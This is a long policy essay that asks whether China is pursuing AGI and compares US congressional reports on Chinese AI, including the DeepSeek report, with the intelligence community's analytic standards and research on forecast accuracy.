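Several leading Chinese developers say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI was DeepSeek's goal, and that money had never been the company's problem but the embargo on advanced chips was. On an earnings call in February 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. Days later, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In a speech that September, Wu described AGI as a step towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

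Executives benefit from talking like this because ambitious goals attract researchers and investors. Liang's statement deserves more weight than most because, at the time, High-Flyer was funding DeepSeek and the company was not looking for outside investors.

The companies have far less computing power than their American rivals. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. According to the figure Luong cited, Alibaba's three-year budget is less than a sixth of what four American companies invested in 2025 alone. A Chinese company may sincerely want to build AGI but lack the computing power to compete with American companies to do so.

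This makes China's behavior difficult to interpret. The German broadcaster DW describes Chinese companies as having turned to open models built on "good enough" technology because of American limits on chips. If that is right, their cheap, efficient models show what they could build with the chips they had, and are little evidence of what they would build with more. Liang's complaint suggests that DeepSeek, at least, would have trained larger models. Evidence that China has chosen a different path from the United States must therefore come from before the chip controls, or from what officials have written.

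The outcome could also depend on money, whatever the founders want. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as more a question of economics than of ability, and criticizes the simple story that China is sure to catch up. Companies that give away their models need to earn enough elsewhere to pay for the next ones.

### What the Chinese government supports

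The 2017 national plan, which the Commission cited in 2024, aimed for China's core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries more than 10 trillion. Factory robots, medical software and surveillance systems could all count towards those totals.

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued detailed guidance for the "AI+" initiative. The guidance sets adoption targets for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030, but it sets no date or performance target for AGI. Four months earlier, Xi Jinping had told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI development should be oriented towards applications.

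Some official texts suggest otherwise. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence". As Luong warned, the phrase can mean any broadly capable AI. But Chinese researchers also use it for human-level AI, so it is unclear from the wording alone what the Politburo meant.

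The city of Beijing also backs a research institute devoted to general AI. In March 2023 its director, Song-Chun Zhu, a delegate to a national advisory body, proposed that China pursue AGI as it had once pursued "two bombs, one satellite", the state program that produced its nuclear weapons and first satellite. His proposal resembled the Commission's Manhattan Project recommendation, which came more than a year later, in 2024. It would be a mistake to treat either as national policy, and there is no public evidence that China's central government adopted Zhu's proposal.

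The joint report adds evidence about what the Chinese government wants from open models. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who described combining cheap technology exports with ties that make users dependent. These passages support the committees' claim that China wants foreign customers to rely on its technology. They are weak evidence of a race to AGI, since a government trying to reach it first and alone would have good reason to stop its companies from giving away their best models. Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Such limits would suggest a change in strategy, although Beijing might just want to charge more.

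The Chinese government can pay for part of the work towards AGI without having made AGI its goal, so it is difficult to separate state money from private ambition. For example, an official may approve a computing center to help local manufacturers, and a developer may then use it to train a frontier model. According to the committees, state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing help leading developers sustain heavy losses. Bank of America forecast in 2025 that the government could supply as much as $56 billion of China's AI capital spending that year.

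### How specialists read the evidence

William Hannas makes the best-documented case that China is serious about AGI. In *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023), he and his colleagues had experts assess Chinese scientific papers and concluded that the papers supported China's public claim to be pursuing AGI. The review went beyond chatbots to include research on brain-inspired computing and on systems that learn and reason more like people. Someone who follows only language models could miss progress on these other routes to AGI.

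Papers are good evidence that Chinese researchers, many of them at state institutions, are working on a problem, but they are weaker evidence of national priorities. Governments fund many lines of research that they don't expect to produce results soon, and American agencies have funded research into human-like AI for decades without running a crash program.

Kyle Chan told the Select Committee that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI. He gives more weight to what the government asks ministries and industries to do. Chan has the better case on that evidence, because the "AI+" guidance has dates and adoption targets that officials have to meet, while the Politburo's sentence on AGI had neither.

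The policies in these texts may change. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (2025), by Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes a government that has moved back and forth between promoting AI and controlling it. Leaders tightened control when they felt confident about the economy and Chinese technology, and loosened it when they feared falling behind. On this account, a government that now favors industrial uses could turn to AGI quickly if its leaders came to believe, perhaps partly because of an American crash program, that AGI was near and that the United States was about to get it.

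Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University questions whether being first would matter as much as the Commission assumed. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries have gained lasting power from general-purpose technologies by spreading them throughout the economy. In the late nineteenth century, the United States pulled ahead by training large numbers of engineers and using new machinery widely, although Germany led in several advanced sciences. If AI follows this pattern, "AI+" is a sensible way to compete rather than a sign that China lacks ambition. Ding has also found that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so it may struggle with this strategy.

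People who expect a race to AGI can answer that electricity and machine tools never improved themselves. An AI that could do the work of AI researchers might turn a lead of a few months into a much larger one before a rival had time to copy it. Ding's historical cases can't rule this out. The possibility is a reason to care who builds such an AI first, but it isn't evidence of whether Beijing shares that view.

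Helberg's statement that "China is racing towards AGI" is therefore a reasonable description of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's stated goals, within the limits of their chips. It goes beyond the public evidence as a description of state policy, because that evidence shows a government that mainly wants AI in its factories, services and exports. An order to concentrate the country's scarce chips in one or two laboratories at the expense of "AI+" would be better evidence of a state race, because it would show the government giving up something it has publicly promised so that it could get AGI sooner.

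## How do these reports differ from an intelligence estimate?

Intelligence analysts must explain how good their evidence is, how likely their answer is to be right and what else might account for the facts, but no rule required the Select Committee to do so. If the White House had asked an analyst in April 2025 how far China trailed the United States in AI, the analyst would have had to meet these requirements with much the same conflicting evidence as the committee had, perhaps with some secret reporting added.

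The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, sets the rules for their analysts in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). James Clapper, then the director, signed the current version in January 2015. Later amendments added yearly training for analysts and made the ombuds who hears their complaints more independent. The directive covers all the agencies' analytic work, from short daily reports to formal estimates, but it doesn't apply to Congress.

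### The analytic standards

Analysts have to meet five standards. They must be objective, which means examining their own assumptions, considering contrary information and revising an earlier judgement when new developments call for it. They must be independent of political considerations, so they may not shape a judgement to help a particular policy or audience. Their work must reach officials in time for them to act on it. It must draw on all the relevant information, and analysts should point out important gaps and work with intelligence collectors to fill them. Finally, analysts must follow nine "tradecraft" standards:

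1. Describe the sources behind each judgement, including their age, their access to the facts and any motive or bias.
2. Explain the uncertainty in major judgements, including what is missing from the evidence.
3. Separate information from assumptions and judgements. When an argument depends on an assumption, state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong.
4. Assess plausible alternatives, especially when an unlikely event would have large effects.
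5. Address the implications for the officials who will read the work.
6. Argue clearly and logically, with the main message first and the important evidence on both sides.
7. Explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones on the same subject, or confirm that it hasn't changed.
8. Make the most accurate judgement the evidence allows, precisely enough for someone to check it later, and don't avoid hard questions for fear of being wrong.
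9. Use charts, maps or tables where they work better than text.

The standard on alternatives would suit Michael Kuiken's worry that China might be further ahead than anyone knew. An analyst would treat hidden Chinese progress as one hypothesis, estimate how likely it was and name the signs that would raise or lower that estimate. The Select Committee suggested some good places to look when its DeepSeek report recommended that agencies monitor the researchers, data centers, energy projects and chip smuggling networks most important to Chinese progress towards AGI.

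### Likelihood and confidence

When analysts express a likelihood, they must use terms from a fixed scale:

| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
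| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts should use only one of the two sets of terms. If they mix them, they must add a disclaimer that the paired terms mean the same thing. The scale stops at 99 percent, so it has no term for certainty. It also leaves out "could" and "may", which are true of almost anything, so a writer can defend them whatever happens.

Confidence describes how strong the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. Someone can give a coin flip a 50 percent chance of heads with high confidence. Someone who knows nothing about two football teams might also give the home side a 50 percent chance, but with low confidence, because news of one injured player could change the estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. For example, a reader told with "high confidence" that an attack is "likely"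 may remember only that an attack is coming.

### How agencies write an estimate and record dissent

The best-known formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, which comes from the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts and outside experts. An account published by AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the steps. The council first circulates terms of reference, which set out the main issues and assign the drafting. One or more analysts write a draft, and senior officials from all the intelligence agencies review it together, which can take a long time. The heads of the relevant agencies and the director of national intelligence then formally consider the result.

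By law, an estimate must include agencies' alternative views whenever the council considers that appropriate. An agency that disagrees can explain why in the text or in a footnote, so readers can see who disagreed and about what. Individual analysts who think someone has distorted their work can complain to an ombuds. In contrast, the commissioners voted only once on their whole 2024 report, which left no record of any doubts about the AGI proposal.

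Estimates also avoid policy advice. The directive forbids analysts to let a policy preference influence their judgements, though it doesn't explicitly ban recommendations. An analyst who has recommended chip controls has a reason to find that they are working, and officials who oppose the controls could reasonably distrust that analyst's next estimate. Analysts may still discuss a policy's probable effects. They could write that losing access to Nvidia's chips would delay a Chinese company's next model by a year, and leave elected officials to decide whether the delay justified cutting off the chips.

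The rules grew out of the agencies' mistaken judgements about Iraq's weapons. In October 2002 they judged in a National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. American forces invaded five months later, and inspectors found neither weapons stockpiles nor an active nuclear program. The agencies had stated their main conclusions with far more certainty than their sources supported, although the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement in the estimate itself. In 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, which also responded to the attacks of September 11, 2001. ODNI's *Objectivity* quotes the act's requirement that ODNI make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective, independent of politics, based on all sources and sound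 in its tradecraft. Those requirements became the five standards of Directive 203, which first appeared in 2007. ODNI now reviews samples of the agencies' work against the standards and reports its findings to Congress, but Congress's own China bodies face no such review.

The standards help only if the agencies' leaders respect them. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty*, by a former CIA manager, recounts a case from 2025. The council had judged it unlikely that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang's activities in the United States, which contradicted the Trump administration's public position. The intelligence director's chief of staff told the council to revise the assessment so that nobody could use it against the director or the president. The revision softened the language but kept the judgement, and the director, Tulsi Gabbard, then fired the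 council's acting chair and deputy.

The pressure has continued. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked clearances are teaching intelligence officers to stay silent. In June 2026 an acting director removed about 50 people in less than a week (DiMolfetta, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*, 2026). By November the CIA was reluctant to lend staff to the council, according to *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (Intelligence Online, 2026). Under this pressure, analysts could follow every tradecraft standard on paper and still avoid a conclusion about Chinese AI that the White House would dislike. It is therefore better to compare Congress's reports with the written standards than with any particular estimate.

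### The two reports against the nine standards

ODNI has a scale for rating analysis against the directive. Van Gelder (2019), a researcher on reasoning, questioned whether the scale is reliable or valid, and said the document describing it does not appear to be public. The marks in the table are also a matter of judgement, and another reader might raise or lower some of them. The marks for the Commission cover the AI part of its 2024 chapter and the chapter's findings, recommendations and implications.

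| Standard | Commission's 2024 AI chapter (USCC) | DeepSeek report |
|---|---|---|
| Describes sources | Mostly. Checks Huawei's claims against outside analysis (p. 182); warns that military contract data are old (p. 200) | Partly. Has 43 endnotes (pp. 11–14), but relies on unnamed executives without discussing their motives (pp. 1, 6) |
| Explains uncertainty | Partly. Warns that AI models are hard to compare (p. 194); gives no likelihood or confidence level for AGI (p. 171) | Partly. Gives a likelihood for distillation, but no confidence level of the committee's own (p. 6) |
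| Separates information, assumptions and judgements | Partly. Attributes estimates of the gap to named sources (p. 195); leaves out the assumptions behind the AGI program (p. 171) | No. Calls the extent of data transmission "unconfirmed", then treats the route as fact (p. 4) |
| Assesses alternatives | Partly. Gives reasons why China's military may limit its use of AI (pp. 201–202); does not ask whether China is seeking AGI (p. 171) | No. Hints at a sinister reason for weak encryption without considering carelessness (p. 4) |
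| Addresses implications | Yes (pp. 233–235) | Yes (pp. 9–11) |
| Argues clearly and logically | Partly. Puts findings first (p. 170), but the top recommendation does not follow from them (p. 171) | Partly. Has a clear main message (p. 1), but contradicts itself on data (p. 4) |
| Explains changes | Partly. Refers to the Commission's 2023 work on research papers (p. 199); does not explain whether the AGI proposal is new (p. 171) | Mostly. Had little earlier work to compare, but notes what Congress had focused on until then (p. 6) |
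| Makes precise, checkable judgements | Partly. States clearly who leads in chips and models (p. 170); gives no date or test for AGI (p. 171) | Partly. Gives chip numbers (p. 7), but no test for the three-month lead (p. 1) |
| Uses visuals | Yes. Compares Huawei's and Nvidia's technology in a diagram (p. 183) | Yes. Charts Nvidia's revenue from China and Singapore (p. 8) |

Outsiders can check both reports much more easily than a classified estimate. Garrison Lovely found technical errors in the Commission's chapter on the day it came out. An estimate may describe its sources perfectly, but only cleared readers can see the description, so the public has to trust that the agencies' own reviewers caught any mistakes. The DeepSeek report was also timely, appearing within three months of R1's release, while officials were still working out how to respond.

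Some of the Commission's work is careful enough for an intelligence estimate. After reporting Huawei's claims for its Ascend 910B chip, the Commission cited a Center for Security and Emerging Technology analysis that found the chip was a smaller improvement over Huawei's earlier one than advertised. Huawei had also reduced the number of active processing cores, probably because of manufacturing problems or limited factory capacity. The Commission reported that China had produced about 575,000 AI papers to the United States' 359,000, but it warned that volume is a flawed measure, pointed to China's high retraction rate and noted that American papers received more citations.

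The Commission was less careful about the stakes. According to the chapter's abstract, whichever country leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor" (p. 169). Later, AI leadership "has the potential to reshape" that balance (p. 180), and the balance "could shift" if China pulls ahead (p. 233). A reader can't tell whether the commissioners thought this outcome certain, probable or possible. Jacob Helberg was more cautious than the abstract when he told Martina and Tong (2024) of Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change "can often" shift the global balance.

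The chapter falls furthest short of the standards for an intelligence estimate on the AGI program, the Commission's largest request. An intelligence analyst would have had to state the assumptions the chapter leaves out and warn Congress that, if they were wrong, it might spend billions of dollars on something nobody could build in time.

The Select Committee's report does worst at stating assumptions and considering alternatives. It called DeepSeek's censorship "a calculated effort" to expand China's control over information worldwide (p. 4), and on the next page described Chinese laws that require AI companies to censor their products. A company that was just obeying those laws at home might produce the same model without any plan to influence foreigners. The committee stated one assumption more openly, writing that without transparency DeepSeek's outputs "must be assumed to serve Beijing's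 strategic interests" (p. 5). The directive favors stating assumptions this way, but an analyst would also have had to consider the possibility that the assumption was false.

### How certain was the distillation finding?

The Select Committee's claim that DeepSeek copied American models appears with several different degrees of certainty, sometimes on the same page.

| Where it appears | Wording | On the directive's scale |
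|---|---|---|
| Report, section heading (p. 6) | "Potential" unauthorized distillation | No equivalent |
| Report, finding (pp. 1, 6) | "highly likely" | About 80–95% |
| Report, supporting details (p. 6) | DeepSeek personnel "infiltrated" US models | Stated as fact |
| Minority's press release | "was likely trained" on unlawfully obtained material | 55–80% |
| Majority's press release | "was trained" on unlawfully obtained material | Stated as fact |

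The directive doesn't include the term "highly likely", but its closest equivalents are "very likely" and "highly probable". If the committee made a hundred judgements at this level and had gauged its certainty well, between five and twenty would be wrong. The majority's release, published by the House Select Committee on China, presents the judgement as certain. In it, Moolenaar said "We now know" that DeepSeek had exploited American models.

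The Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP erred in the other direction. Their release said "likely", and on the directive's scale a "likely" judgement should be wrong 20 to 45 times in a hundred. That made the finding noticeably less certain than in the report Krishnamoorthi had just put his name to. The Democrats may only have been shortening the phrase, but because the committee had no agreed scale, neither party's staff had a reason to notice that dropping one word changed the finding.

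The report also uses the words "high confidence", but to describe the industry leaders' confidence. The committee never stated its own, although it was relying on OpenAI's account of records that it doesn't appear to have examined. Because "high confidence" appears near "highly likely", a reader could easily take the two together as near certainty.

The finding combines several claims, which makes its likelihood harder to judge. DeepSeek's staff had to extract outputs from American models, use them to create DeepSeek's own model and break the law in doing so. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the first claim has a 90 percent chance of being true. If it is true, the second has a 90 percent chance, and if both are true, the third has an 85 percent chance. The chance that all three are true is

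0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.69

Each step is "very likely", but the whole finding is only "likely". An analyst would have judged the steps separately, so readers could have seen that the legal claim needed different evidence from the technical one. The committee called the distillation "unlawful" in its executive summary, but in the detailed finding it wrote only that DeepSeek had violated American companies' terms of service.

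OpenAI's letter contained part of an alternative explanation. The company wrote that DeepSeek had "likely also used leading open-source AI models" to create training data, which DeepSeek could have done without getting around anyone's safeguards. The committee quoted this sentence but did not discuss what it meant for the finding.

The press releases also changed some of the numbers. The report found that DeepSeek altered or suppressed answers on politically sensitive topics in 85 percent of cases. The majority's release applied the figure, as "more than 85%", to all of DeepSeek's responses, whatever the topic. Both releases said DeepSeek was reportedly developed using over 60,000 Nvidia chips, while the report cited an estimate that the company *had* at least 60,000.

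### Rewriting "closer to three months"

The DeepSeek report opens with an unnamed American AI executive's remark that the US lead in AI is "closer to three months" than to 18. An analyst could have used this remark, but only alongside other evidence, such as the release dates of o1 and R1. OpenAI had also told the committee that DeepSeek, and not another American company, was the first to deploy a model replicating its reasoning models (p. 7). With the evidence available in April 2025, an estimate might have read:

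> When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, the model was likely less than six months behind the best publicly available American reasoning model on published mathematics and coding tests. There is a roughly even chance that it was more than six months behind on unfamiliar problems. Confidence in both judgements is low because they rest on release dates and mostly self-reported test scores. An American AI executive put the overall US lead at about three months but did not name a model or test. The executive probably knows one company's unreleased models well, but that company may benefit if Congress believes the race is close. Both judgements also assume that companies release their best models soon after finishing them. If American companies hold back stronger models for longer than Chinese companies do, the US lead is longer than the release dates suggest. DeepSeek may instead have quickly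 reproduced one American method, perhaps with the help of American models' outputs, and remained well behind in other areas. Independent tests on unpublished questions would help to show which explanation is right. If other Chinese companies also matched American advances within six months, that would suggest the short gap was not unique to DeepSeek.

The opening sentence names a model, a date and a type of test, so someone could later show that it was wrong. Nobody could do that with the executive's remark, because an "AI lead" might also include chips, where China was much further behind. The rewritten version gives six months instead of three because the gap depends on whether you count from OpenAI's preview of o1 or the full release, and because R1 might not have matched o1 on every test.

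A judgment can be "likely" and still be held with "low" confidence. On the available evidence, a gap of less than six months was more likely than not, but one good independent test could have changed the odds considerably. A member of Congress who knew this might have paid for more testing before voting on anything expensive.

The estimate is about ten times as long as the executive's remark and would not work well as the opening of a press release. But most of the extra length is for readers who want to check the reasoning. A busy member of Congress could stop after the statement that confidence is low and still understand the gap better than someone who read only the remark.

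### Can advocates follow these standards?

Both bodies could object that advocacy is their lawful job. Congress created the Commission to make recommendations as well as to report, and Axios called its annual report a roadmap for Congress as it shapes policy. The House authorized the Select Committee only to investigate and recommend, so a report without recommendations would leave half its work undone. Voters elect the Committee's members to take positions and can remove them. Intelligence analysts are unelected, which is a good reason to keep them out of policy, but that reason doesn't apply to members of Congress.

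This answers the standard on political independence well, but not most of the others. A committee can argue for chip controls and still disclose that its main source competes with the company the committee accuses. Experts at the *Government-Private Sector Analytic Tradecraft Standards Conference* (2020) discussed how organizations outside the US agencies, including companies, universities and allied governments, apply analytic standards of this kind.

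The standard on using all available sources could apply only in part, because neither body can direct intelligence collectors to find a missing fact. But the Commission can draw on its classified briefings, and both bodies can state what they don't know, as the Commission did with its old data on military contracts.

Adopting fixed terms for likelihood would take almost no effort. The Commission and the Select Committee could print the directive's scale at the front of each report, give a confidence level for each main finding, and require press releases to use the findings' exact wording. The Commission could also list the assumptions behind each major recommendation. The commissioners could still have proposed an AGI program, but they would have had to state in writing their belief that China might build AGI first, where others could examine it.

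Alternative explanations would be harder for the Select Committee to include, because the Chinese threat has been a premise of its mandate since 2025. The minority's staff is well placed to write them because it already works separately from the majority's staff. It could add a page to each report with the best innocent explanation for the main findings. On DeepSeek, that page might have covered careless encryption, lawful chip purchases and training data from open models. When the two parties agree about China, as they largely did on DeepSeek, the minority has less reason to look for such explanations, so the committee might do better to ask an outside specialist.

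Both bodies could also explain why they changed their positions. The directive's rule would have required the Select Committee to explain why it changed its account of the Singapore chip case, and the Commission to tell Congress why quantum technology had replaced the AGI program.

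## Are estimates written to these standards more accurate?

The Select Committee could follow every rule in Directive 203, such as describing sources honestly, considering alternatives and stating a clear likelihood, and still be wrong about DeepSeek because the evidence was misleading. Congress's China bodies would gain most from copying the rules if doing so made such mistakes rarer.

Researchers have not directly shown that estimates written to these standards are more accurate. Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that the claim depends on three assumptions: that different people apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to accurate judgements. They tested the first two and left the third for later. According to National Intelligence University (2024), supporters of the directive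 and many of its critics agree that it has raised the minimum quality of analysis, but not necessarily the quality of the best work.

### How well analysts forecast

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Canada, whose analysts don't work under the American directive. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East and Africa that 15 government analysts made between 2005 and 2011. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave each forecast a probability. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division later determined which events had happened.

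The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent for 94 percent of the forecasts. They also did well on the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074, which has three parts:

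0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016 = 0.074

A forecaster who knew only how often the events happened overall would have scored 0.240. The Canadian analysts improved on this by 0.182, or 76 percent, by distinguishing the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. In an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, the best political experts managed about 20 percent on the same measure. The Canadian analysts lost 0.016 because their probabilities didn't quite match how often the events happened.

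Most of the small loss came from too much caution. When the analysts said 75 percent, about 90 percent would have been closer to the truth, and when they said 90 percent, the event was nearly certain. They were most cautious on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. The Select Committee's majority made a similar adjustment when its press release presented "highly likely" distillation as fact, but it had no record of past forecasts to justify the change. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations to study their own records before making their forecasts more extreme.

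Tetlock was not convinced that the Canadians were better than the experts he had studied. Tetlock and Mellers noted in their reply, *Judging political judgment* (2014), that 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead, while many of those in Tetlock's study looked five years ahead or more. The questions may also have been easy, since the analysts got nearly perfect scores on more than half of them. A weather forecaster in Phoenix will usually be more accurate than an equally skilled one in St. Louis, where the weather changes more. Mandel and Barnes's follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, examined 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which could be scored. The analysts were again accurate and too cautious, and the results did not support the idea that they succeeded mainly because the topics were easy.

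Neither study tests analytic standards, because there was no comparison group of analysts working without them. The results are also of little use in settling some of the main disputes over Chinese AI. Mandel and Barnes scored only predictions, and about a quarter of the judgements they found were explanations of past or current events. One dispute of that kind is whether DeepSeek built R1 from OpenAI's outputs, and outsiders may never learn enough to score an answer. Anyone who names a test in advance can, however, score a prediction of how many months Chinese models will trail American ones next December.

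American agencies could keep such a record of their own forecasts. But *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence organizations don't track how accurate their forecasts are. In the experience of Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (*Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, 2010), many people in the American agencies resisted scientific measurement and preferred to have experts review the reasoning. ODNI's checks against the directive are reviews of this kind. A reviewer can see whether an analyst has explained a likelihood, but usually has to wait for events to learn whether the forecast was accurate.

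### Do reviewers agree?

Marcoci and colleagues gave 41 postgraduate students a version of ODNI's rating scale and asked them to score 27 reports on invented intelligence problems, with three students scoring each report. The students' agreement was only 0.29 on a measure where 1 means perfect agreement. In a second experiment, 36 other students first spent about 45 minutes scoring a sample report in small groups, and their agreement was 0.61.

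Training probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The higher figure comes from only ten reports, which the researchers chose because the first students had disagreed about them most. Agreement would probably have improved somewhat on a second try even without training. The students who scored the same report had also practiced together, so they may have learned to agree with each other more than to apply the scale as someone outside the group would.

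Averaging scores from several raters makes them much more reliable. In a larger trial, 15 trained raters each scored 64 such reports. Reliability was 0.37 for a single rater's scores, 0.61 for the average of three raters and 0.90 for the average of all 15. Anyone grading the Commission's or the Select Committee's reports against the directive would also get more reliable scores by using several raters.

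Some of those raters complained that the scale gave a report marks for including even a weak element. One said that a report had scored highly without addressing the question. A committee that adopted the standards could similarly add a paragraph of alternatives to each report without taking any of them seriously.

### A technique that changed the form but not the answers

Directive 203 also requires analysts to use reasoning techniques that reveal and reduce bias. One popular technique is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst makes a table with possible explanations across the top and evidence down the side, marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation, and chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it. An analyst could use it to compare smuggling, lawful purchases and rented computing as explanations for DeepSeek's chips.

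*The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. Half were assigned at random to learn it in a half-day session and then use it. Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and figures on how common each trait was in each tribe. The right answer was the tribe with a 46 percent probability. Of the trained analysts, 36 percent chose it, compared with 33 percent of the others. Random guessing would have been right 25 percent of the time.

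The technique did change how the analysts worked. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts considered which facts best distinguished between the tribes, compared with eight of the 25 others. But only three of the trained analysts considered the tribes' sizes, compared with 13 of the others. Size matters because a man picked at random is more likely to come from a large tribe, but the technique includes no guidance on this. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to think that filling in the table makes analysts more accurate.

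The 50 analysts also gave a probability for each tribe. The four probabilities should add up to 100 percent, but the totals averaged 177 percent in the trained group and 154 percent in the other. Adjusting each analyst's answers to add up to 100 percent, then averaging all 50 sets, helped much more than the training. It removed 61 percent of the error, although much of this gain came just from smoothing out extreme answers.

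Techniques like this one may be useful in other ways. In a small sample of intelligence publications, RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* found that those using structured techniques covered a wider range of possible outcomes. That would help a Congress worried about surprise, even if the analysts were no better at picking the most likely outcome. But some of the publications did not make clear their key assumptions or the logic of the technique, and RAND suggested controlled experiments to find out what the techniques contribute.

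### Analysts against outsiders

Starting in 2011, IARPA, the research arm of the American intelligence agencies, paid teams of outsiders to compete in forecasting world events. Tetlock and Mellers led the winning team, whose best groups achieved Brier scores similar to the Canadian analysts' over similar time frames. The forecasters and the analysts answered different questions, so the scores don't show who was more accurate.

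The winning team's best method of combining forecasts had an error score of 0.15 in the tournament, about 35 percent lower than the 0.23 of a classified prediction market in which intelligence analysts bet points on events. Part of the difference came from how the two sides combined individual forecasts, so it doesn't show that the volunteers themselves were 35 percent better. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls it a misconception that the "superforecasters", the best of the volunteers, were 30 percent more accurate than analysts with access to secrets, a popular claim that came out of the tournament. Still, secret information did not give the analysts' market an obvious advantage.

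Researchers have also compared that market with the agencies' written reports. They turned passages from 41 reports, published between 2012 and 2014, into 99 questions about the future. Experienced analysts then read the reports and estimated the probability they implied for each question. The market's forecasts were on average 11 percentage points closer to what happened than these estimates were. The analysts' own opinions seem to have influenced how they read the reports, so the test partly measured those opinions as well as the reports.

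More importantly, on 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, the probabilities they inferred from the same report differed by 50 percentage points or more. By then, the agencies had worked under the first version of Directive 203 for years. The probability scale in the 2015 version may have reduced these disagreements.

Congress could use this method at little cost. Each year, the Commission could publish a few questions and ask its staff, outside forecasters and technical specialists for probabilities. One question might be whether CAISI will find, by a given date, a Chinese model less than four months behind the American frontier. After a few years, readers would know whose forecasts deserved the most weight.

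### What the agencies have said about Chinese AI

The American agencies' main public statement is the annual threat assessment, which they present to Congress each spring. In March 2025 they wrote that Beijing wanted to displace the United States as the top AI power by 2030, according to BusinessWorld's *China poses biggest military, cyber threat to US, intel chiefs say*. They called it almost certain that China had a national strategy for this, which means 95 to 99 percent on the directive's scale. They could be so sure because the Chinese government had published this goal eight years earlier. The judgement is about what China wants and doesn't include a probability that China will succeed.

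The next assessment, released on March 18, 2026, now lists AI and quantum computing under a main heading for technological challenges (Wang, 2026, *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment*). In it, the agencies called AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China "the most capable competitor" (Defense One, 2026, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*). Few people would disagree, but China could be the most capable competitor whether it was two months or two years behind the United States.

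Defense One also pointed out that the 2026 assessment left out AI's role in disinformation. A year earlier, the agencies had expected the Chinese military to use language models for disinformation. The directive requires analysts to explain a changed judgement, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the danger has shrunk or the subject has become unwelcome.

The table compares some of the agencies' statements with those from Congress's China bodies.

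| Date | Source | Statement | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Annual threat assessment | China wants to be the top AI power by 2030 | Evidence that Beijing has a different goal |
| April 2025 | DeepSeek report, quoting an executive | The US lead is "closer to three months" | Unclear, because the executive named no test |
| March 2026 | Annual threat assessment | China is "the most capable competitor" | A more capable competitor elsewhere |
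| March 2026 | The Commission's *Two Loops* | The largest American training run used about 33 times as much computing as the largest Chinese one | Evidence of a larger Chinese run |
| September 2026 | Joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI | Six leading Chinese developers ran industrial-scale distillation campaigns | Account records that contradict it |

The Commission's staff paper gives the most precise and checkable comparison. The agencies' most specific public claim is in an advisory about distillation, not in either threat assessment. The agencies also had no clear advantage in timing. The 2025 assessment came out two months after R1 and three weeks before the Select Committee's DeepSeek report, but it was an annual survey of threats worldwide. The Select Committee's report had 16 pages on the company readers were asking about, though several of its claims were weak.

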